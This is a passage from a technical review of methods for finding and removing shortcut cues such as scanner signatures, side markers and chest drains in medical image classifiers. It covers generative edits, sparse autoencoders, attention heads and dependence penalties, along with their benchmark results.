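Chroma-VAE has the best worst-group accuracy, but random guessing would score about 50% in both columns. The method seems to have removed most of the dependence on the source along with most of the ability to detect pneumonia. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the VAE, which doesn't model X-rays well enough to keep all the useful features. The first part may also have absorbed signs of pneumonia. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in photographs of faces with an added blue patch, where the first part absorbed useful information besides the patch.

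Pal and colleagues, whose method adds noise to each latent number in proportion to its correlation v with the label, also penalise the classifier if the noise changes its output. For small amounts of noise, this penalty is approximately:

penalty = α² × sum over the latent numbers of v² × (sensitivity of the output to that number)²

Here α sets the overall strength of the noise. The sensitivities are the entries of the Jacobian matrix, so this is a form of Jacobian regularisation. A latent number with a correlation of 0.8 gets 16 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.2, whether it encodes a scanner or a tumour.

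Pal and colleagues also tested their method on digits whose colour was unrelated to the label, so there was no shortcut. It scored 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training, a drop they consider modest. When colour matched the label for every training image, their method scored 70.3% on images with the colours reversed, while ordinary training scored 0%.

But the digits are an easy test of the assumption, because the dataset was designed so that the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than the digit does. The label separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, an arbitrary grouping that no single feature of the handwriting is likely to predict, and 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong. For two balanced yes-or-no variables, the correlation is twice the rate of agreement, minus 1, so even a perfect reading of the digit correlates with the label at only 0.5, compared with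 0.8 for colour in the standard version. A harder test would pair an obvious sign of disease with a weaker scanner cue.

Both methods also struggle when the cue is complex. On photographs of birds whose background always matched the species type in training, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% for Pal and colleagues' method, 23.9% for ordinary training and 11.2% for Chroma-VAE. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that a whole background may contain too much information to fit their assumption. A site signature that affects contrast, sharpness and noise together may resemble a background more than it resembles the colour of a digit.

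Pal and colleagues' method reached 87.3% on the birds when they started from a pretrained network, but that training set included some birds on the other background. They also chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires background labels, and a hospital can't label a cue it doesn't know about.

### Cues lost in the reconstruction

A β-VAE can miss a cue that a classifier relies on heavily. Klein and colleagues also tried their method on the COVID-19 X-rays, but the latent numbers did not capture the side markers because the markers were too small. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues audited had responded strongly to the same kind of marker.

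The difference comes from the loss function. Müller and colleagues shrank their images to 128 by 128 pixels, so a 40-by-40 marker on a 1,024-by-1,024 X-ray becomes 5 by 5, or 0.15% of the image. If the autoencoder leaves the marker out, it adds reconstruction error only in those pixels, while a small error in the patient's position affects edges throughout the image. A classifier's loss depends much less on the marker's size than on how well the marker predicts the label.

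A β-VAE can also leave out faint noise, and classifiers can learn both kinds of cue. Pedersen and colleagues describe an experiment with planted cues in which probes detected uniform noise in a network's early layers and a small red square in its later ones.

Larger images preserve more detail, but they make VAEs less stable and are harder to rebuild. More latent numbers also help, but they give a person more traversals to interpret. *Detecting Unforeseen Data Properties with Diffusion Autoencoder Embeddings using Spine MRI data* (2024) proposes replacing older image generators with a diffusion autoencoder, which rebuilds an image by gradually removing noise. The researchers noticed two anomalies in the resulting map of the dataset and used the model to look for explanations.

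Sometimes it is enough to look at the images. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) reports that a good deal of text, markers and medical equipment was visible in the corners of images from another COVID-19 collection. Looking works for visible cues, but not for the faint noise.

Using the labels to train the encoder could also help expose small cues. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the faces with the blue patch, then trained a separate decoder to rebuild the images from the classifier's internal features. In the rebuilt images, the patch was sharp, but the faces with the patch were blurred and looked much the same. The classifier had kept the patch and discarded most of the detail that distinguishes one person from another. Training a VAE only to rebuild images would do little to encourage this.

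## Inspecting a trained classifier through edited images and sparse features

An autoencoder trained only to rebuild images can leave out a small marker that a classifier relies on. One remedy is to include the classifier in the generator's training, so the generator has to reproduce whatever affects the classifier's score. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google did this with a method called StylEx in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023).

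### How StylEx works

The method has four stages:

1. Train a classifier, and continue only if it performs well on held-out images (an AUC of about 0.8 or more).
2. Train an image generator to rebuild the classifier's training images without changing the classifier's output.
3. Search the generator's latent numbers for those that change the output most.
4. Show the resulting edits to a panel of experts, who propose what each one means.

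The generator is a modified StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN2 normally starts from random noise, but Lang and colleagues replaced the noise with an encoder so that the generator can rebuild a particular patient's image. Training penalises differences between the original and rebuilt images, and between the classifier's outputs and internal activations for the two. The penalty on the classifier's output encourages the generator to draw even a small side marker if the classifier relies on it.

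In the third stage, a program raises and lowers each latent number by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, generates the edited images and runs the classifier on them. It ranks the latent numbers by the share of images in which the prediction changes by more than 0.15, and discards any that push the prediction in opposite directions. This ranking depends on the classifier's response, whereas the dataset search with variational autoencoders ranks latent numbers by their association with the label.

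### What the panel concluded

The team tried StylEx on eight tasks. From photographs of the front of the eye, the classifiers predicted cataract, low haemoglobin and poorly controlled blood sugar. From photographs of the retina, they predicted high blood pressure, smoking and sex, and from chest X-rays they predicted abnormality and race. The panel included machine learning engineers, social scientists and a specialist in each kind of image. The table lists some of the attributes the panel discussed.

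| Prediction | Change in the image | Effect on the score | Panel's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Higher | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left ventricle | Higher | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Higher | Probable confounder |
| Poorly controlled blood sugar | Thicker pale ring around the cornea | Lower | Probable selection effect |
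| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Higher | Possibly portable machines |
| Black race | Higher collarbones | Lower | Probable confounder |

Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner attribute was also correlated with the classifier's score for female sex. The panel thought developers would have to deal with this confounder before considering the model for use. The panel had expected the opposite result for the ring around the cornea, because both the ring and higher blood sugar usually come with age. It pointed out that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain may be healthier.

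These explanations are much less certain than the classifier's responses. Portable X-rays tend to show the collarbones higher, and the panel expected more portable X-rays among Black patients because of their higher hospitalisation rates. Higher collarbones should then have raised the score for Black race, but they lowered it. The panel suggested that the mix of patients in the training data could explain this. Because the explanation can be adjusted to fit either direction, it is weak evidence of why the classifier responds as it does.

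The paper is also inconsistent about exposure. The results section links abnormality to darker, overexposed images, while the abstract links it to underexposure, which makes an X-ray lighter. Lang and colleagues present the panel's readings as hypotheses and report that experts couldn't interpret some attributes.

### When an edit misleads

The main objection to this kind of audit is that it uses one opaque network to explain another. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing generators, a GAN and a diffusion model, on a brain tumour classifier and a skin lesion classifier. The GAN changed most of the brain predictions, but its edited images resembled one another far more than the original images did. This suggests that it had learned one narrow edit that worked on almost every image. Someone looking at these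 images would see the edit that the generator repeats and might mistake it for the classifier's main cue.

Kelly and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a generator. For a scan that the classifier labels healthy, it finds the most similar scan labelled diseased, and identifies a minimal set of pixels in the second scan that are both sufficient and necessary for the diagnosis. It then shifts a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those pixels' values until the diagnosis changes. This succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within a fairly strict limit on visible change, and for 67% of the skin images within a looser one. The generators did better on skin lesions when the limit was looser still.

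Editing a rectangular patch directly avoids the biases of an image generator, but the patch may not resemble anything in a real scan. If the prediction changes, this shows that the classifier is sensitive to those pixel values at that location. A rectangular patch is also poorly suited to finding cues such as contrast or noise, which affect the whole image.

A generator can also change the disease together with the site. Suppose that 80% of scans from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with 10% from another. A generator that learns to turn the first hospital's scans into the second's may clear the lungs as well as change the contrast, because most scans from the second hospital have clear lungs. If the classifier's score for pneumonia then falls, the fall may be entirely justified. Several checks help:

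- **Make no edit.** Pass the image through the generator unchanged and see whether the classifier's score moves. Any movement comes from the rebuilding.
- **Check that the requested factor changed.** According to *Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (2025), causal image generators with standard training may ignore the factor that they are supposed to change. A separate classifier can test for this.
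- **Check that the disease did not change.** A radiologist who doesn't know which images are edited can compare the lungs before and after.
- **Limit the edit.** The method in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* adds or removes a suspected cue, such as a pacemaker, and uses a mask to leave the rest of the image mostly alone.
- **Repeat the change with real pixels.** DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped side markers between X-rays.

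Restricting what an edit can change also restricts what an auditor can find. *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, for example, changes only the shape of the brain, so its edits can't show whether the classifier uses the scanner's contrast. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) proposes making several separate edits of each image, because earlier methods tended to mix several changes in one edit. Edits can still mix a cue with the disease if the two always occur together in the training images.

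### Removing the site from a Parkinson's classifier

Auditors who already suspect a cue can measure how much a classifier's performance depends on it. MIDAS's *Parkinson’s Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data* describes what led one team to do this. The team trained a classifier for Parkinson's disease on more than 1,800 brain scans from 40 centres. Clinicians trusted it because its saliency maps highlighted the expected regions, but its accuracy dropped suddenly when the team tested it at a centre left out of training. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson’s disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024) asked whether the disease classifier was in effect classifying scans by site.

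A classifier might not use the site information in its features, so Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, measured the effect of removing it. They used T1-weighted MRI scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 with Parkinson's and 409 without. They trained what they call a causal generative model and used it to remove one attribute at a time from the activations of the classifier's penultimate layer. Removing the site lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex changed it by 0.004.

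Vigneshwaran and colleagues describe the difference as a 9% gain from using site as a shortcut. The difference is 0.09 in AUC. Since chance is 0.5, the classifier lost more than a third of the 0.24 by which it had exceeded chance.

*Harmonization with Flow-based Causal Inference* (2021) shows how a causal generative model can produce such a counterfactual. The model treats each measurement as a function of known causes, such as age and site, and a noise term that stands for everything else about the person. The program works out a person's noise value from the measurement, changes the site and recomputes the measurement with the same noise. Suppose a measurement averages 10 at site A with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 at site B with a standard deviation of 1. A person who measures 13 at site A is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the counterfactual value at site B is 7.5.

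The model has to separate the effect of the site from the effect of having a higher proportion of people with Parkinson's there. Suppose two sites have equal numbers of people, but 80% at one and 20% at the other have Parkinson's. The disease lowers a feature by 2 units at both sites, and the scanners have no effect. Among people with the same diagnosis, the feature has a standard deviation of 2, and its AUC for Parkinson's is 0.76. The site averages differ by 1.2 units because of the disease alone. A model that attributed this difference to the site would subtract it, and the AUC would fall to 0.67, although no shortcut existed. A causal model that treats the diagnosis as a separate cause should avoid this mistake, but only if it estimates the two effects well.

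The result for sex shows that the removal procedure doesn't always damage performance, but this is a limited control because removing nine sites may alter the activations much more than removing sex does. Repeating the test with shuffled site labels would show how much of the 0.09 comes from the procedure itself. Testing on a sample in which Parkinson's is equally common at every site would also help, because site doesn't predict the disease there.

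*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (Wong, Pegios and colleagues, 2026) looks for reliance on a known cue without editing images. The researchers train a classifier for the cue on the same features as the disease classifier and compare the weights of the two. If both put large weights on the same features, the disease classifier may be using the cue. The method detected shortcuts that the researchers had deliberately induced. In a model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound, the classifier's weights aligned with those for birth weight but not with those for the scanner. However, low alignment doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the two classifiers can put large weights on different features that are strongly correlated with each other.

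*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) combines edited images with a statistical test of whether predictions stay the same when a sensitive attribute changes, and applies the method to two large chest X-ray collections. Like the two previous methods, it requires someone to name the attribute first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A network may represent thousands of properties of an image with only a few hundred numbers, so each number contributes to several of them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a longer list of which only a few entries are active at once, in the hope that each entry stands for one property. For a feature list x, it computes:

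h = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

Here h is the longer list and x̂ is the rebuilt feature list. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise:

loss = squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × sum of the entries of h

The second term makes active entries costly, and λ sets the cost. Some versions drop this term and keep only the k largest entries.

Suppose a model represents each image with two numbers. A chest drain adds a multiple of (1, 0), fluid beside the lung adds a multiple of (0, 1), and a side marker adds a multiple of (0.71, 0.71). An image with only a marker has the features (0.71, 0.71). An autoencoder with an entry for each property could rebuild this as 0.71 of a drain plus 0.71 of fluid, with a sparsity penalty of 1.42λ, or as one marker, with a penalty of λ. The second penalty is lower, so it uses the marker.

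The same preference for few active features can hide a shortcut. If drains and fluid nearly always appear together, the sparsity penalty is lower for one merged feature than for two separate ones. The autoencoder may then learn a single feature for both, much as the β-VAE merges correlated factors.

To interpret an entry, a person or a language model looks at the images that activate it most and describes what they share. This description is only a guess. To test whether the classifier uses the entry, a researcher can set it to zero, rebuild x from the remaining entries and run the classifier's final layer on the result.

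### Muting features linked to a known cue

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used this procedure on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured bandages appeared in 50% of the benign training images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, so an ordinary classifier tended to label a malignant lesion with a bandage as benign. The team calculated how strongly each sparse entry correlated with the presence of a bandage and set the top 1% of entries to zero, without retraining the classifier.

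The table gives accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with bandages. It compares the method with deep feature reweighting, which retrains the final layer on images labelled with the diagnosis and whether there is a bandage.

| Network and labelled images per group | Original classifier | Retrained final layer | Muted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 25 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet50, 200 | 33.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
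| AlexNet, 25 | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| AlexNet, 200 | 38.6% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Muting worked far better than retraining for ResNet50 with few labels, but for AlexNet, retraining already did better with 100 labelled images per group. Muting also worked for ResNet50 when all the labelled images were benign, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.3% at 25 images per group. This is useful because malignant lesions with bandages are rare.

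The large gain for ResNet50 is good evidence that the muted entries affected the diagnosis. But the paper gives no results for muting random entries, or for passing the features through the autoencoder without muting any. Without these controls, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from removing bandage information specifically. On a dataset of birds, accuracy stayed high until more than 70% of the entries were muted. Ahsan and colleagues interpret this as showing that shortcut and disease features separate cleanly, but it could also mean that most entries contribute little to the prediction.

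### When every collapsed lung has a drain

Muting the features that correlate with a cue requires labels for that cue. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid needing these labels by asking a language model which sparse features looked suspicious. They trained a pneumothorax classifier on 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and half showed neither, so the classifier could fit the training labels by detecting either one. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain.

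The image encoder was a frozen model pretrained on chest X-rays, with a linear classifier on top. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 entries, 64 of them active at a time, and kept the 120 entries that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. A language model then rated each entry from 0 to 10. It gave 24 entries a score of at least 8 when prompted to look for tubes and lines, and 38 when prompted to look for any cue that isn't itself evidence of a collapsed lung. The 38 included entries for drains, heart monitor leads, lettering and image borders.

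Fel and colleagues used the high-scoring entries to find eight directions in the encoder's features, then retrained the linear classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the training data were balanced by drain. Several versions of the classifier trained with the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. The eight directions also contained almost all of the drain direction that the team had calculated separately from labelled images. The overlap was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete, compared with about 0.10 for eight random directions.

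This is a promising way to find a cue that nobody has labelled, but the experiment still relied on drain labels. The 600 X-rays used to calculate the directions were selected to include equal numbers with and without drains in each diagnosis, which required knowing which images showed drains. The team also needed drain labels to choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The accuracies are imprecise because each group in the test set has only 25 patients, so one patient changes a single run's result by 4 percentage points. Even the balanced reference, at 56.0%, is only slightly better than guessing.

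Chest drains are a well-known problem in published work on pneumothorax, so a language model may recognise them more easily than a new cue. A feature that responds to faint noise would be harder to describe from its images, and the language model might not rate it as suspicious.

### Features from an untrained network

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of entries even when the network behind it has learned nothing useful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on features from 909,873 CT and MRI slices. The features came from BiomedParse (pretrained on biomedical images), DINOv3 and, as a control, an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

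Some autoencoders explained up to 91.5% of the variation in the untrained network's features. But their sparse features predicted anatomy with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for the original features of the trained models. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the sparse features are meaningful.

Wesp and colleagues also scored how consistently each entry responded to particular organs. For the images that activated an entry most, they multiplied the overlap in visible organs by how few different organs appeared. Across autoencoders, the average score of the ten best entries ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 for DINOv3, 0.04 to 0.39 for BiomedParse and 0.04 to 0.20 for the untrained network. The last two ranges overlap, so some settings gave BiomedParse entries no more consistent than those of random weights, although Wesp and colleagues say the untrained network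 falls well below both trained models.

They then had a language model describe the 100 most consistent entries of each trained model, and had a second copy pick the right description for each entry from five options. It picked correctly for 83 DINOv3 entries and 70 BiomedParse entries, compared with 20 expected by chance. The wrong descriptions came from other entries at random, so many may have been easy to reject, such as a description of a brain MRI shown with an abdominal CT scan. The dataset contained no diseased cases, so the study supports reading anatomy and type of scan from sparse features but does not show whether those features separate a sign of disease from a site signature.

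### An attention head that responds to lettering

Researchers can also look for a shortcut in the network's components. A vision transformer divides an image into patches. Each of its attention heads gives every patch a weight, which determines how much that patch contributes to the head's output, and the weights add up to 100%. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined all 144 heads of a transformer pretrained on everyday photographs. On one chest X-ray, one head put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch in the top left corner, which contained lettering. No other head put more than 12.4% on any patch.

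In 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays (62%), this head put more than twice as much weight on that corner as on the centre. The same was true of 79% of 200 NIH images, and two other transformers had similar heads. When the researchers replaced the corner with a computer-generated continuation of its surroundings, the head's weight on the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in affected images and barely changed in the others. This supports the claim that the head responds to something in the corner, probably the lettering.

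To test separately whether a diagnosis depends on it, the researchers switched off the head in a transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays, and 10 of 200 predictions changed. Predictions changed for 4.9% of affected images and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off three suspicious heads changed predictions for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. A second classifier also showed no difference between the groups.

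Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry information about the lettering, so the shortcut remains but output tests don't detect it. A simpler explanation is that these classifiers didn't use the lettering much. The head already existed in a model that had never been trained to diagnose X-rays, so it can't have developed by learning that certain lettering goes with disease. It may simply respond to small areas of high contrast. Comparing the classifiers' diagnoses before and after removing the lettering would test this more directly, but the paper reports only how the removal affected attention.

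The head's behaviour also persisted after further training on 200 X-rays, with 121 of the 123 affected images still affected. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore leave such a head in place for a later classifier to use.

### Finding a cue and measuring it

The methods differ in whether someone has to suspect the cue beforehand, and in what they measure on the classifier.

| Method | Can it find an unnamed cue? | Evidence that the classifier uses it |
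|---|---|---|
| StylEx | Yes, if the generator reproduces it and a person recognises it | Score changes after an edit |
| Sparse features rated by a language model (Fel and colleagues) | Yes, if the language model recognises it as suspicious | Worst-group accuracy changes after a penalty |
| Minimal pixel edits (Kelly and colleagues) | Sometimes, if it is local | Diagnosis changes after an edit |
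| Attention heads (Muhumuza and Kalenzi) | Sometimes, if it attracts concentrated attention | None found |
| Counterfactual removal (Vigneshwaran and colleagues) | No | AUC changes after removal |
| Comparison of weights (Wong and colleagues) | No | Weights align with those for the cue |
| Muting by correlation (Ahsan and colleagues) | No | Worst-group accuracy changes after muting |

Once someone has named a cue, researchers can label and measure it on real images. To follow up the eyeliner finding, a team could label a few hundred eye photographs for make-up, then compare the classifier's scores for women with and without eyeliner who have similar ages and haemoglobin levels. If those with eyeliner still scored higher, the difference could not be an artefact of the generator.

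## Separating disease features from confounder features

A developer who has labelled a confounder in the training data can use supervised splitting to keep it out of the diagnosis. In the version that Müller and Berens tested, the disease part of the latent representation, z₁, and the confounder part, z₂, each have a linear classifier, and training minimises:

loss = ½ (disease cross-entropy + confounder cross-entropy) + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

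D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts over a batch of images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the confounder is the scanner, for example, its cross-entropy trains the network to encode the scanner in z₂, and the penalty discourages it from also encoding the scanner in z₁, the disease part. With λ at zero, the network can freely encode the scanner in z₁ too, which helps it predict the disease whenever scanner and disease are correlated.

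### Ways to measure dependence

Ordinary correlation is a poor choice for D because it only detects straight-line relationships. Suppose z₁ is −1, 0 and 1 in three images, and z₂ is 1, 0 and 1. Here z₂ is the square of z₁, so z₁ determines it completely, but their correlation is zero. Distance correlation detects such relationships by comparing distances between images:

1. Calculate the distance between the z₁ values of every pair of images in the batch and put the results in a table. Make a second table for z₂.
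2. From every entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, average the products and take the square root. This gives the distance covariance of z₁ and z₂.
4. Divide it by the square root of (distance covariance of z₁ with itself × distance covariance of z₂ with itself).

The result lies between 0 and 1, and for the three images it is 0.56. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the two parts are independent. The parts can be lists of different lengths. A developer can also do without a confounder part. *Parkinson’s Disease Recognition Using Decorrelated Convolutional Neural Networks* penalises the distance correlation between a network's features and the bias variable itself.

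Mutual information measures how much one part reveals about the other, but it is hard to calculate for long lists of numbers. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains an extra network, T, to tell genuine pairs, in which z₁ and z₂ come from the same image, from pairs shuffled between images. The estimate is:

average of T over genuine pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

Suppose half the patients are ill, the scanner matches the diagnosis in 95% of images, and each part encodes its own label perfectly. The best possible T gives 0.49 nats. A worse T gives a lower figure, so the encoder might reduce the penalty by making T less accurate while the parts remain dependent. Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024) object to the method for this reason in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* and use distance correlation instead.

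Adversarial training keeps a single latent representation. A second classifier learns to predict the confounder from it, while the encoder learns to make that classifier fail:

encoder loss = disease cross-entropy − λ × confounder cross-entropy

### The 2026 benchmark

Müller and Berens compared these methods on three datasets, extending a smaller comparison in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024). The first dataset contained handwritten digits, with line thickness as the confounder. In the second, CheXpert, the network had to detect pleural effusion, and the confounder was the patient's sex. The third contained optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are cross-sections of the retina. The network had to detect drusen, small deposits beneath the retina, and the confounder was an artificial filter that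 removed a narrow band of fine detail.

For each dataset, the researchers selected training images so that the confounder matched the diagnosis (or the digit group) in 95% of them. They tested the networks on the dataset's standard test set, on a balanced set with no correlation, and on a reversed set in which 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training. The standard sets did not have the 95% correlation, and the standard OCT set had no filtered images.

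They also tried rebalancing the data by resampling the rare combinations until these were as common as the others. At 95%, the network sees each rare image about 19 times as often as a common one. The table gives the average AUC over five training runs.

| Method | CheXpert, balanced | CheXpert, reversed | OCT, balanced | OCT, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
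| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On CheXpert, rebalancing accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding distance correlation raised the reversed AUC by only 0.01, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.04 to 0.05. On the reversed OCT set, it raised the AUC by 0.08 and reduced the standard deviation from 0.09 to less than 0.01. This is better evidence for splitting, although the OCT confounder was a fixed filter, which is unlikely to match the effects of real scanners. On the reversed digits, the AUC was 0.88 for the baseline, 0.97 with rebalancing and 0.98 with distance correlation added.

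Distance correlation did little on CheXpert without rebalancing, probably because a dependence penalty discourages correct diagnoses when the disease and confounder labels are correlated. MINE should have the same problem, yet it worked well without rebalancing. Its dependence estimates may have been too low to discourage correct diagnoses, but the benchmark didn't test this.

Unlike an ordinary disease classifier, the baseline also learned to predict the confounder, sex. This could have made sex more prominent in the shared encoder and easier to use as a shortcut, so the benchmark may overstate how badly an ordinary classifier would do.

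### Testing for leaks

Müller and Berens checked the split by trying to predict each label from each part. They assigned each image the most common label among its 30 nearest neighbours in that part. They used the balanced test set, where guessing is right about 50% of the time. If the split worked, each label should be predicted well from its own part and no better than chance from the other. The table shows the accuracy on CheXpert.

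| Prediction | Baseline | Rebalancing | Distance correlation and rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion from the disease part | 68% | 76% | 80% |
| Sex from the disease part | 85% | 67% | 54% |
| Effusion from the sex part | 63% | 57% | 54% |
| Sex from the sex part | 89% | 90% | 86% |

The disease part of the baseline's representation predicted sex better than it predicted effusion. Rebalancing reduced this leakage of sex information, and adding distance correlation nearly removed it. The two methods had almost the same AUC, so AUC alone would not have shown the difference in leakage.

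As with other probes, a leak doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on the confounder. After rebalancing on the digits, line thickness could be read from the disease part with 84% accuracy, slightly above the baseline's 80%, but the reversed AUC had still risen from 0.88 to 0.97, so the classifier must have made little use of thickness. The absence of a leak is more informative, since a classifier can't use information that its input doesn't contain, but it is harder to establish for larger networks. Each part in the benchmark had only two numbers, so nearest neighbours would reveal most patterns, but the same test might miss a confounder in a part with hundreds of numbers.

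*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (2026) uses another test to evaluate a framework that separates disease from age, sex and site. For each patient, the test ranks the other patients by similarity in one part of the representation and by similarity in a recorded property, then measures how well the two rankings agree. The ranking for each property agreed strongly only with the ranking from the part meant to represent that property.

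The benchmark also included a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which did badly. With rebalancing, the confounder could be predicted from the disease part with 98% accuracy on the digits and 96% on OCT, higher than in the baseline. Müller and Berens suggest that the method is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula could encourage copying between the two parts. It minimises the difference between the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂, which would be identical if one part were an exact copy of the other.

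### Correlation strength and cost

How much these methods help depends on how strongly the confounder predicts the disease in training. Müller and Berens varied this correlation from 70% to 98% and tested each network on data where it was reversed. On the digits, no method improved much on the baseline at correlations up to 85%. At 95%, most methods gained 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC, and at 98% the best gained 0.25 to 0.30. On OCT, gains appeared at about 90% to 93% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. On CheXpert, several methods already helped between 70% and 85%, so a natural confounder may matter at weaker correlations than an artificial one. But adversarial training without rebalancing became worse on CheXpert above 90%.

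MINE took much longer to train because its extra network needs several updates for each update of the encoder. On CheXpert it took 52 minutes, compared with 6 for the baseline, 2 for rebalancing and 3 for rebalancing with distance correlation. On the digits it took more than eight hours, while rebalancing with distance correlation took three minutes. For a single known confounder, rebalancing is the obvious method to try first, and adding distance correlation increases training time only slightly.

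All these experiments used a known, labelled confounder, and every test set came from the same collection as its training set. The benchmark therefore shows that a network can stop relying on a chosen cue, but not that it will work at a new hospital. Müller and Berens note that a network may switch to another shortcut once it loses the one under study.

### Cameras and retinal photographs

Müller, Koch and colleagues applied distance correlation to a confounder already in the data. They used 75,989 photographs of healthy retinas from an American screening system, which recorded the camera type in 14 categories. They designed one network to represent the patient's age group with four numbers and the camera with twelve.

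Without a penalty, the age part of the representation predicted the camera with an accuracy 28 percentage points above chance, compared with 45 points for the camera part. When the researchers replaced age with ethnicity, the ethnicity part predicted the camera almost as well as the camera part did (44 versus 47 points above chance). The distance correlation penalty reduced these leaks, and each part still predicted its own label.

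The penalty needed careful tuning. Training with batches of 8 or 64 images removed less camera information than training with larger batches, so the researchers normally used 512. Small batches may also help explain why distance correlation did poorly on CheXpert, where Müller and Berens used batches of 50. At a correlation of 95%, only two or three images in such a batch break the pattern, compared with about half after rebalancing. The comparison with the retinal network is rough because that network's parts were longer, which makes their dependence harder to estimate. At λ = 2 and above, the penalty was so strong that even the age part was of little use for predicting age.

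The team also built the split into an image generator based on StyleGAN2. They added a third part of 16 numbers for everything else about the patient, since age and camera are not enough to generate a retinal image. A user can replace one part with the same part from another patient and see how the image changes. This makes the representation easier to inspect than those in the benchmark's networks, which don't produce images.

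The generator did not fully separate patient features from the camera. When it was used with ethnicity instead of age, the penalty reduced how accurately the camera could be predicted by 7 points from the ethnicity part and by 5 points from the part for other patient features. But in a plot of the ethnicity part, Indian patients still fell in the same clusters as images from one Canon camera, so swapping this part could also change traces of the camera. The blood vessels in the generated images were not always intact, which would matter for many eye diseases. All the patients were healthy, so the study can't show whether the split improves diagnosis.

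### Several confounders at once

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual information penalty to several confounders. Its network has one part for the main task and one for each confounder, and a single MINE estimate measures the dependence between the main part and all the confounder parts together.

In one experiment, the network had to classify people as younger or older from brain MRI scans. In the training data, age group was 90% correlated with both sex and source study (the German NAKO or the UK Biobank). Another experiment used CheXpert, with pleural effusion as the main task and sex and age as the confounders. The table gives main-task accuracy on test sets that kept, removed or reversed the training correlations.

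| Method | Brain, kept | Brain, removed | Brain, reversed | Effusion, kept | Effusion, removed | Effusion, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% | 82.6% | 64.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% | 77.7% | 76.4% | 70.3% |
| Distance correlation | 96.2% | 73.4% | 41.7% | 87.8% | 69.0% | 42.2% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 76.5% | 70.4% |

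Fay and colleagues emphasise the brain scan test set with the correlation reversed, where MIMM-X did slightly better than rebalancing. But rebalancing was nearly 5 points better when the test set had no correlation, which is the more realistic case. On X-rays without the training correlations, the two methods were equally accurate. Both methods also removed nearly all information about sex and source study from the main part of the brain network, so that these could be predicted from it only at about chance level.

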